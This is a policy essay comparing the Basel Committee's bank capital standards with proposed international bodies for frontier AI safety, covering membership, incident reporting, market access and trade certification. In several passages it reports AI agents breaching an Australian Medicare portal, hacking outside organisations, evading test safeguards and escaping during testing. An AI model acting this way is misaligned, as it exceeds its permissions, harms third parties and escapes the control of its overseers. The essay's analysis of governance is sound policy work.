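Tailoring is meant to reduce supervisors' work, and most countries that tailored their rules told the World Bank and the Basel Committee that it had. But they also reported strain on supervisors as one of their main difficulties, and they had solved that problem only to a limited extent. Supervisors have to choose the thresholds, decide borderline cases consistently and answer banks that think their competitors got a better deal. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that tailored had assessed whether it worked.

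The survey did not count staff hours, but some of the work clearly doesn't shrink with the size of the office. If designing a tailored rulebook takes two people a full year, it uses 40% of that year's staff time in an office of five and 0.4% in an office of 500. The countries that most need simpler rules are therefore least able to spare the staff to write them.

### Whether poor countries need a standard designed for them

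In their Global Solutions Initiative brief on developing countries, Thorsten Beck, Emily Jones and Peter Knaack say the Committee should build proportionality into the standards instead of leaving each regulator to retrofit them. They argue that Basel II and III deal at length with risks that hardly exist in simple banking systems, such as complex derivatives, but may not deal adequately with swings in commodity prices and foreign capital. The standard method for credit risk also relies on rating agencies that cover few companies in poor countries. Citing James Barth and Gerard Caprio, they add that poor countries have good reason to strengthen bank regulation, but the Basel standards may not be the most effective way to do it.

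The Committee tried something similar in Basel II, which included a simplified method for credit risk written with developing countries in mind. According to the brief, the Committee never revised the method to match Basel III, although developing countries kept bringing up the cost of complexity in consultations. The brief also recommends that the Committee assess effects on poor countries before it agrees a standard, and include more low-income countries in its consultative group.

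Defenders of a single minimum reply that the rules are already flexible. The Basel text offers simple methods alongside complex ones, and non-members need not follow it at all. Some complaints in 2012 were about things the text already allowed. Malaysia and Thailand, for example, wanted to use signals besides the ratio of credit to GDP when deciding whether to raise the credit-boom buffer, and the Committee's guidance let them. The 2012 study also pointed out that the reforms were partly meant to make overextended banks shrink.

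A common minimum also protects countries from each other's banks. If every country designed its own rules, a host supervisor would have to study each set before letting a foreign bank in. Rojas-Suarez, who criticises the risk weights, still credits Basel III with making banks in developing countries more stable. It is uncertain whether Basel III caused that improvement, since many of those banks held more capital than it requires even before it was introduced.

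Both sides accept tailoring, and they differ mainly on whether a poor country can use that freedom in practice. Some countries in the 2021 survey had adopted full or stricter rules to satisfy rating agencies or to keep their banks' accounts with foreign banks, which they use to make payments abroad. Zamil and Rojas-Suarez both stress that these countries need international recognition for rules that depart from the Basel text. The joint statement approves of tailoring in general, but no one certifies a particular country's version as equally safe. If tailored rules do drive away foreign business, banks in countries that use them should lose more of these accounts than banks in similar countries that adopted the full text. Testing this would do more to settle the dispute than another survey of regulators' motives.

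Rojas-Suarez proposes a compromise in which regulators would set risk weights from local borrowers' repayment records, and the Committee would endorse the method. This might raise the weights on loans to small firms, and governments that want more of that lending would then have to pay for it openly, for example through guarantees. The Committee might object that dozens of national weights would make banks' capital ratios impossible to compare. To avoid this, Rojas-Suarez suggests setting the weights by region, so that neighbours with similar economies share the data and the work.

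## Setting up a similar body for frontier AI: members and consultation

Bank supervisors agreed in 1988 on what a capital ratio is, so they can argue over whether a loan to a small firm should have a risk weight of 85%. Governments have no such shared measure for frontier AI. A body modelled on the Basel Committee would have to decide what its standards measure while still choosing its members, and the choice of members would affect the measure.

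### What a standard would contain

Proposals for frontier AI standards mostly cover four subjects. Capability tests check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Security rules protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Release conditions are what a developer must do before offering a model to the public or to selected customers. Incident reports notify the authorities when a model has caused harm or got past its controls.

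The rule on reporting incidents is the easiest to write. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed that developers report incidents within 72 hours and test frontier models before deployment, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. An authority can check the date on a report, although it may never learn of unreported incidents.

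Capability tests are much harder to standardise. Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model that completed more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. A tester in one country might run a model with its default settings and see it complete 15. A tester in another country might spend a week improving the instructions and get the same model to complete 30. The model would need extra safeguards only in the second country, though both testers followed the rule. The Basel Committee had a similar problem when banks used their own models and reported very different risk-weighted assets.

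### Law, company rules and technical standards in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

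Each jurisdiction wrote these rules for itself, and some officials see little need for more. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*).

Leading developers also have their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company promises to have in place when a model reaches them. The company sets the levels and can change them. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*,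 claims about safety still rest on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from suppliers they choose.

Technical standards are further behind. The main international committee for AI standards is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It had published 31 standards by August 2024, according to the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Until then, standards bodies had concentrated on vocabulary and AI in general, and had done little on frontier safety.

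In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the nearest thing to a common testing method among governments. It advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that a computer can grade. It also covers capability elicitation, the problem in the hacking example, and warns that evaluators who skip this step may seriously misjudge what a model can do.

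The guide excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It explains how to obtain a reliable score but not how to interpret it, so an evaluator can't learn from it which score is too high for release. The Basel standards, by comparison, define the capital ratio and also set a minimum of 8%.

### The government clubs that already exist

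The network that wrote the guide is the closest thing to a Basel Committee for AI. Its members are government institutes and offices that test advanced models for Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator.

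The network's work so far consists of joint tests and advice. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Kenya among the participants, and a Kenyan institute can contribute knowledge about language that larger institutes lack. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

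Members of the network have promised much less than members of the Basel Committee. They have not committed to putting the guide into law, and they do not review each other's rules. NIST (2026), the US standards agency whose AI centre represents the country, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Basel Committee members promise not to pursue only national interests.

Outsiders take part mainly through events. Industry leaders and civil society groups joined the network's meeting in Seoul in July, according to the British AI Security Institute's web page *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's guide also builds on guidance from the American centre, which took public comments on its draft. Governments outside the network seem to have no standing forum like the FSB's regional groups, although members also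 hold discussions at international AI summits.

Even members have little power over developers. The British institute, probably the best known, cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It also depends on the US government, which until 11 October 2026 was blocking American companies from giving it early access to their models, according to Reuters. A bank supervisor would likewise struggle to assess a bank if it had to ask a foreign government for the accounts.

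Through its Hiroshima Process, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code covers testing, security and incident reporting. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies report on themselves, so the scheme has the same weakness as the self-reports on bank supervision.

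Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Its members can support the process's code of conduct and discuss how to use it, but they had no part in drafting it because the G7 had finished the text six months earlier. The European Commission's main public consultation on the draft principles behind the code lasted one week.

The G20 is the only one of these clubs that includes both the United States and China. Its leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's in 2019, but they have not written a safety standard for frontier models. The country holding the yearly presidency sets much of the agenda and invites guests, so a non-member's access can change from year to year. Even members aren't assured of an invitation, since President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami.

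| Club | Governments in it | Main output on AI safety | How other governments take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Joint tests and a guide to testing | Conferences and summits |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 7 countries and the EU | Code of conduct, company reports | Friends Group |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | General principles | As guests of the presidency |

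The United Nations has a scientific panel that summarises evidence on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every country, but neither writes standards. The *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review of the evidence, also draws on a much wider group than the clubs do. Representatives nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advised on the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments have found it easier to let many countries discuss the evidence than to let them help write rules.

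### Proposals that borrow from finance

*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "geotechnology stability board" modelled on the FSB. National regulators and standard-setters would work through the board to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with the largest banks.

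When Bremmer and Suleyman called for inclusive AI governance, they mainly meant that governments should give technology companies a role in it. They also wanted it to have no gaps, since a single country or company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Preventing gaps requires many governments to cooperate. The FSB is an awkward model for winning their cooperation, because Helleiner criticized it for expecting most countries to follow rules they had little say in.

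The authorities on an AI stability board would also have far less power over companies than bank supervisors have, which weakens the comparison with banks. A supervisor can force a bank to close by withdrawing its licence, but no government licenses AI developers in that way.

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues compared several possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly check compliance. The paper's comparisons include the Basel Committee and the FSB. A separate institution would spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and an expert commission would build agreement on the risks. Countries without developers would get help and evidence under this plan, but it is less clear how they would influence the standards.

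Huw Roberts and colleagues doubted the value of any new central body in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They argued that rivalry between states makes it hard to agree on one, and that existing international institutions already work badly. They preferred to strengthen the current loose collection of bodies. The events of 2026 support their view that agreement is difficult, but are less encouraging about their alternative, because none of the existing clubs has produced a binding release condition or a common duty to report incidents.

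The 2024 policy brief on AI safety institutes compared three groups that could write standards, rating each on how quickly it could respond, how legitimate others would find it and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suited to, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
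| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Common technical interfaces and vocabulary |

These ratings are judgements, but the trade-off is believable. All of the network's ten members except Kenya signed the Seoul Declaration, so the network is close to the first group. The brief suggested that the network's standards might spread by example, and that members could later submit them to the ISO and IEC committee. This would resemble the Basel approach, in which a small group writes a rule and lets others adopt it. According to the brief, China in particular would probably resist such standards as illegitimate.

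The ISO and IEC committee gives every national delegation an equal vote. In 2024 it had 39 participating members, including Brazil and India, and 26 observers. But it usually revises a standard every five years, and much of the expertise on frontier models is outside the committee. On that schedule, a standard for capability tests agreed in 2021 would not have been revised until 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The brief recommended using all three groups for different kinds of standard. This makes sense, but the safety thresholds that matter most to outsiders would come from the group with the least legitimacy.

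AI developers have also borrowed from finance, but their model was FINRA, which US brokerage firms fund and which polices them under government oversight. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar US-led standards body that would vet models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

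The planned authority would set standards for testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg both criticised industry self-regulation that month. Foreign governments would face a further problem, since their regulators would presumably have as little say in the companies' authority as a foreign central bank has in FINRA. The Basel Committee's members, by contrast, are public authorities, so another country's supervisor knows which official to call.

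### Which countries would pass a test of importance

When the Basel Committee admits a jurisdiction, it gives "due regard" to how important that jurisdiction's banks are to international stability. A similar test for AI would give very different results depending on how importance is defined.

| What counts as importance | Countries it would add |
|---|---|
| Developers at or near the frontier | United States, China |
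| Other strong developers or research institutes | Britain, France, Canada and others |
| Chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |
| Large numbers of users | India, Brazil, Indonesia and many others |

Only two countries would pass a strict version of the membership test. The Basel Committee started with about a dozen in 1974 because large international banks were based in many countries. Taiwan would be a difficult case under a wider test. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it has no seat in the Basel Committee, the G20 or the UN, and China would almost certainly object to giving it one in the new body.

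A numerical threshold would not remove the politics, because governments choosing the limit would know which countries it let in. The AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. China would fail a rule that required a country to have a model no more than three months behind the leader, but it would pass with a limit of eight months, at least on this one skill.

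The test is also based only on where models come from. This worked tolerably well for banks because most of the harm from a failing international bank falls on countries where it does a lot of business, and many of these had large banks of their own. But an AI model can cause harm in a country with no developer, no chip factory and few paying customers.

### If the United States or China stays out

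The countries that most want common rules are often not the ones where the developers are based. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, joined by the EU, called for more control over frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to systems that had circumvented the safeguards around tests. The signatories wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly an institution backed by the UN (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China took part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

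The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a second statement, followed in November. It described the risks of frontier models as global and said that no single state, company or organisation could manage them alone. Canada published the same text. Neither statement is a standard, and an AI equivalent of the Basel Committee made up only of such signatories would resemble a committee of host supervisors with no authority over the banks' head offices.

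If the United States stayed out, the standard would not bind the home country of most leading developers. Members could still write rules for models sold in their own markets, but they would need American cooperation to see a model before release, as Britain found in October. If China stayed out, members' developers would face rules that their Chinese competitors did not. China's leading models also tend to have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If a member's developer held back a dangerous cyber capability, an open model might offer it about half a year later, judging by the gap the British institute measured.

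Banking offers an encouraging precedent for starting with the two biggest players, though the United States and Britain were allies with similar banks. In January 1987 their regulators announced a joint proposal on bank capital, so other countries' banks might have to meet a joint rule in New York and London. Japan soon joined the talks, and the Basel Committee published its draft that December. For frontier AI, the 2024 brief identified American suspicion of China's role in international standards as the main obstacle to its second group, and in 2026 neither the United States nor China had signed even the September call.

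If the body included both the United States and China and decided by consensus, as the Basel Committee and the FSB do, either country could block a standard, and the text might end up no stricter than what the two already did at home. A modest standard on incident reports that both accept would probably protect outsiders better than a strict one on capability tests that both ignore. It would also fit the brief's view of what the two countries could agree on.

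### How a country harmed by a foreign model would be heard

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He was also among the leaders who signed the September call, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026).

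Australia is better connected than most countries. It belongs to the network of institutes, the G20, the FSB and the Basel Committee, but it still wasn't warned promptly. At least nine weeks passed between the breach and the notice. A 72-hour rule would have cut that to a few days if OpenAI knew about the breach, since such deadlines normally run from when the developer finds out. California's and New York's laws also have developers report to state authorities, and don't give foreign governments a right to be notified directly.

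Banking rules deal with part of this problem by dividing duties between home and host supervisors. In AI terms, the United States was the home country and Australia the host, although OpenAI's agent had not gone through the approval a foreign bank needs to open a branch. A comparable rule would require the developer to notify the country where the harm occurred at the same time as its home authority, and would let the affected country join the investigation. The duty would have to apply whether or not that country was a member, because agents can also cause harm in non-member countries.

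Authorities would have to judge the harm relative to the size of the affected country, as with a subsidiary that is a tiny part of a global bank but vital to its host country. A breach that exposes the health records of 300,000 people may look small to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it would cover most of Iceland's population.

In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant incidents. They said the registry should eventually become public. A public registry would help even a government with no seat on the body, no testing institute and no contacts in Washington, though it would come too late to limit the damage from a particular breach.

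Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk from AI. If he is right, the case for an authority with sweeping powers is weaker, but the case for reporting incidents is barely affected. Airlines report near misses because most are engineering or human failures that others could repeat.

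Regional groups like the FSB's could collect non-members' views on a draft standard, so that countries are heard before it is adopted and not only after an incident. Observer places in a testing group would probably achieve more, but governments joining one would need somebody who can interpret a capability evaluation, and few have such a person. Germany, Europe's largest economy, decided to create an AI security institute only in June 2026, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes its mandate as still unsettled. A smaller country might do better to share an institute with its neighbours, as Caribbean bank supervisors pool some of their work.

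### Why the FSB's chair wrote about frontier models

In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for the financial system. His previous two letters had dealt with subjects such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

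Bailey asked governments to act on the models themselves, writing that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage how companies develop, release and deploy them (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He wanted priority given to steps that support safe release "on a global basis" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He also asked financial firms to improve their ability to recover from attacks and to make sure their main technology suppliers could do the same. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interpreted the letter as a call to move safety controls from the banks that use AI to the developers that make it.

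*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the letter followed several tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and models under evaluation at the British institute, had acted against outside systems without permission. In April, the FSB had already begun collecting its members' views on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share among regulators and central banks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

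A finance body has a particular reason to care where the controls are, because banks depend on a small number of technology suppliers. Suppose each of ten banks runs its own payment software and has a 1% chance of a serious attack in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are hit in the same year is practically zero. If all ten use one supplier with the same 1% risk, they are all hit together about once in a hundred years. A bank supervisor can tell each bank to keep backups, but it can't make an AI developer hold back a model that finds flaws in the shared software.

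Bailey added that differences in countries' laws and cyber defences "may themselves become a source of vulnerability", since an attack could begin in a poorly protected country and spread. The FSB made a similar argument for regional groups in 2010, when it worried that business would move to countries without the reforms. The risk of attacks spreading gives members a selfish reason to listen to countries with weak defences, and self-interest is usually more reliable than a promise of fairness.

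The FSB can do little of this itself because its mandate is the financial system. In August it said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". When Bailey wrote to the ministers again in October, the AI work he delivered was the finished set of practices for financial firms. Safe adoption of AI across the financial system will stay on the FSB's agenda next year, according to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

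His readers are not much better placed, since finance ministers and central bankers seldom regulate software. But they report to heads of government who could create a body with the right mandate, as G20 leaders did for finance in 2009. The United States will host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

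## Would frontier AI safety standards spread beyond the members?

If the G20 leaders did create a standard-setter for AI, most countries would have no seat on it. A government that adopts a Basel rule can apply it at home because nearly every country has banks, but most countries would have no developer to apply a frontier-model testing rule to.

### What a country without a developer could adopt

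Such a government can still set rules for those who buy, use and host the models. Public procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because a government can choose what it buys without passing a law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. One of them, Japan, uses procurement check sheets to make suppliers of generative AI test their systems, and requires checks before release and after any major update to the model. These rules bind only companies that sell to the government.

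A contract can also give the buyer a say over the supplier's conduct. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes supervising AI developers much as banks are supervised, starting with contracts. Its precedent is the New York clearing house, through which banks supervised each other before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. Supervision under statute later replaced this arrangement. A health ministry could likewise require its AI supplier by contract to report incidents within 72 hours. But a ministry in a small country has little bargaining power, so the supplier may refuse.

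Non-members can also require incident reporting. A government may not be able to order a foreign developer to report, but it can order its own hospitals, banks and telephone companies to do so. India already requires organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, and its guidance now lists AI-assisted attacks among them. Adding AI to an existing reporting duty is easy, but the duty still applies only under its original conditions. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's appointment list without exposing any personal data, for example, a data protection rule might not require a report.

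Some countries without a frontier developer, such as the United Arab Emirates, host large data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested licensing operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they buy, protect the models they hold and report customers who train frontier models. Members would want non-members to adopt this rule, because model weights stolen from a data centre in Abu Dhabi are as dangerous as weights stolen in California.

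Testing capacity is harder to acquire. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body do the technical monitoring for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish. The international body's inspectors could then serve many countries.

### What twenty jurisdictions have done so far

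Schwab and colleagues looked for rules and guidance on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. Their count stops at 30 July 2026.

| Measure | Jurisdictions out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Some rule, guidance, strategy or bill in at least one area | 19 |
| Something in all four areas | 11 |
| Any binding rule of their own | About 10 |
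| A binding duty on developers to test models | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |
| A binding duty on developers to report serious incidents | 1 (the EU) |

(France and Germany, which are in the sample, also apply the EU's duties.)

As with the Basel surveys, the result depends on the question asked. But the 100 non-members in the 2018 banking study had all taken their capital rules from one text or its predecessors, and frontier AI has no such text. The 20 jurisdictions have written different rules on similar subjects. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those.

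A rule's legal status is an imperfect guide to how companies treat it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI, although the guidance is not law. The table may therefore understate the pressure on companies, but it also counts bills that may never pass, such as those in Chile and Nigeria.

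The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found a similar gap. Of the 24 countries it assessed from public information, fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Some of this is copied from the EU's AI Act. Eight of the documents in the 20 jurisdictions refer to the Act or its amendment, and a Chilean expert described the Chilean government's revised bill as closely modelled on it. Other countries have mostly copied the Act's category of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring. Only South Korea has something comparable to the Act's separate rules for the most powerful models.

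Frontier AI rules have spread faster within the United States. California passed its law on frontier developers in September 2025, and that December New York's governor presented her state's law as building on it. Illinois followed in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state resembles a non-member that adopted the members' rule. But Illinois can sue a Californian company in American courts, which would be much harder for Kenya.

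### Market access

Banks that wanted to open abroad gave their governments a reason to adopt Basel rules. Most governments have no similar reason to adopt frontier AI safety standards, because their countries have no developer that wants to enter a foreign market. But if a large market sets conditions for foreign developers, they may meet those conditions everywhere, and the standards would spread without other governments doing anything.

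The EU is the main test. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. It also says a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

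The Commission's first case shows how uncertain the reach of these powers is. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it does not, because of an exemption for research (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

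Experts also disagree about whether companies would follow EU rules outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe both positions. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only to Europeans, which costs little. Iradukunda replies that the EU's code of practice mostly requires measures on the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Each may be right about different measures. A developer that protects its model's weights against theft does so for every market, but it can easily send incident reports only to Brussels.

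Small markets have much less power, but a shared standard would help them. Suppose a country's own safety test costs a developer 5 a year, and the developer earns a profit of 2 a year in each small country before paying for tests. A country that sets its own test will lose the developer. If ten countries accept the same test, the developer pays 5 and earns 20, so it has good reason to stay. Small countries therefore have an incentive to adopt a common text, and that incentive doesn't depend on lenders or investors. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical protocols for AI, warns that standards can shut out companies from poorer countries if compliance costs too much.

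### Home and host countries

A bank's home supervisor can assure a host country that the bank is sound, but an AI developer's home country can also restrict foreign access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

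A letter to one company took two products away from users worldwide, and no other government had to adopt anything. Basel III, by contrast, needed about twenty sets of national rules to cover the members' banks. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a safety standard that the United States and China applied at home would protect people in Nigeria even if Nigeria's government did not know about it.

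The same episode shows the drawback of a home country acting in its own interest. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). When Fable returned, Australian agencies still had no access to Mythos, the model more focused on cybersecurity (Information Age). Countries that rely on a foreign government to control a model may also lose access to it without warning.

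An international standard could make supervision by a developer's home country more useful to other countries. The legal publication Lawfare reported in October that a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If the government shared its findings, other countries could rely on them, but it has shown little sign of wanting to share them, even with Britain.

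### Lenders, investors and regulators' networks

No lender grades a country's AI rules. The IMF and the World Bank review bank supervision because a banking crisis can leave a country unable to repay its debts, and weak AI rules have not yet had that effect. They could ask about AI-related cyber risk in their reviews of financial systems, but that would cover only banks. The World Internet Conference's assessment is perhaps the nearest thing to a review, but it explicitly does not rank countries, and no loan depends on it.

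Investors don't care much about AI safety standards either. An investor in Ghanaian bonds may check whether Ghana's banks follow Basel II, but is unlikely to ask how Ghana tests chatbots. This could change if an AI-enabled attack caused a large loss in a country with weak defences.

Regulators' networks have the clearest counterpart in AI. Kenya is already one of the ten members of the network of AI institutes, where officials can learn from colleagues and take home a published method. Copying that method also protects them from blame, as it does in banking. But the network is small, and poorer countries often join negotiations late. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is the only binding treaty on AI, although it does not deal specifically with frontier models. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in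 2025, after the text was final.

Officials also need access to a standard before they can copy it. The Basel Committee publishes its rules for free, while the ISO and the IEC sell most of theirs, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out. A government-run body would be wise to make its standards free too.

AI rules may spread through bank supervisors' existing networks sooner than through any new one. Schwab and colleagues counted 55 recommendations issued by bodies with enforcement powers, and 15 of them came from financial regulators in four countries. These regulators already license financial firms and meet regularly through the FSB and the Basel Committee. Rules on how banks use AI could therefore spread the way banking standards do, but they would not bind the companies that make the models.

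### Trading only with certified countries

Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give countries the missing incentive to adopt AI safety standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether they had put the international standards into law and could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

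For a country without a developer, this would make the choice of AI supplier affect trade. A Vietnamese clothing company that used a design model from an uncertified country could lose its European customers, even if Vietnam had a certificate. The company would switch models, and a developer in the uncertified country would press its government to join.

The proposal addresses weak enforcement by making punishment automatic. Governments usually dislike punishing a trading partner, and each would prefer that another did it. To get certified, a country would have to write the import ban into its own law, so the ban would apply unless governments agreed otherwise. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

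Their models are aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force's work on money laundering. Money laundering is a better parallel than bank capital because a country could also gain from lax AI rules, and Simmons expected outside pressure to be needed in such cases. A country with no oversight of AI training could attract data centres and developers, while much of the harm would fall abroad. If AI is more like money laundering than bank capital, the quiet spread of the Basel rules is a poor guide, and something like certification would be necessary.

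The scheme would be hard to operate, though, because a country can turn away an aircraft at its border, but a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a shirt. It also needs the biggest markets from the start, and the researchers concede that a few departures could lead many others to leave. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban goods made with most of the world's best models, and few would. Trager and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2023, noting that the great powers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI diverge. They suggested reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice.

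### One country outside the rules

A bank that breaks the rules mainly endangers its depositors, its lenders and the countries where it operates, whereas a single AI developer outside the rules can cause harm anywhere. How much this weakens a standard depends on the kind of harm.

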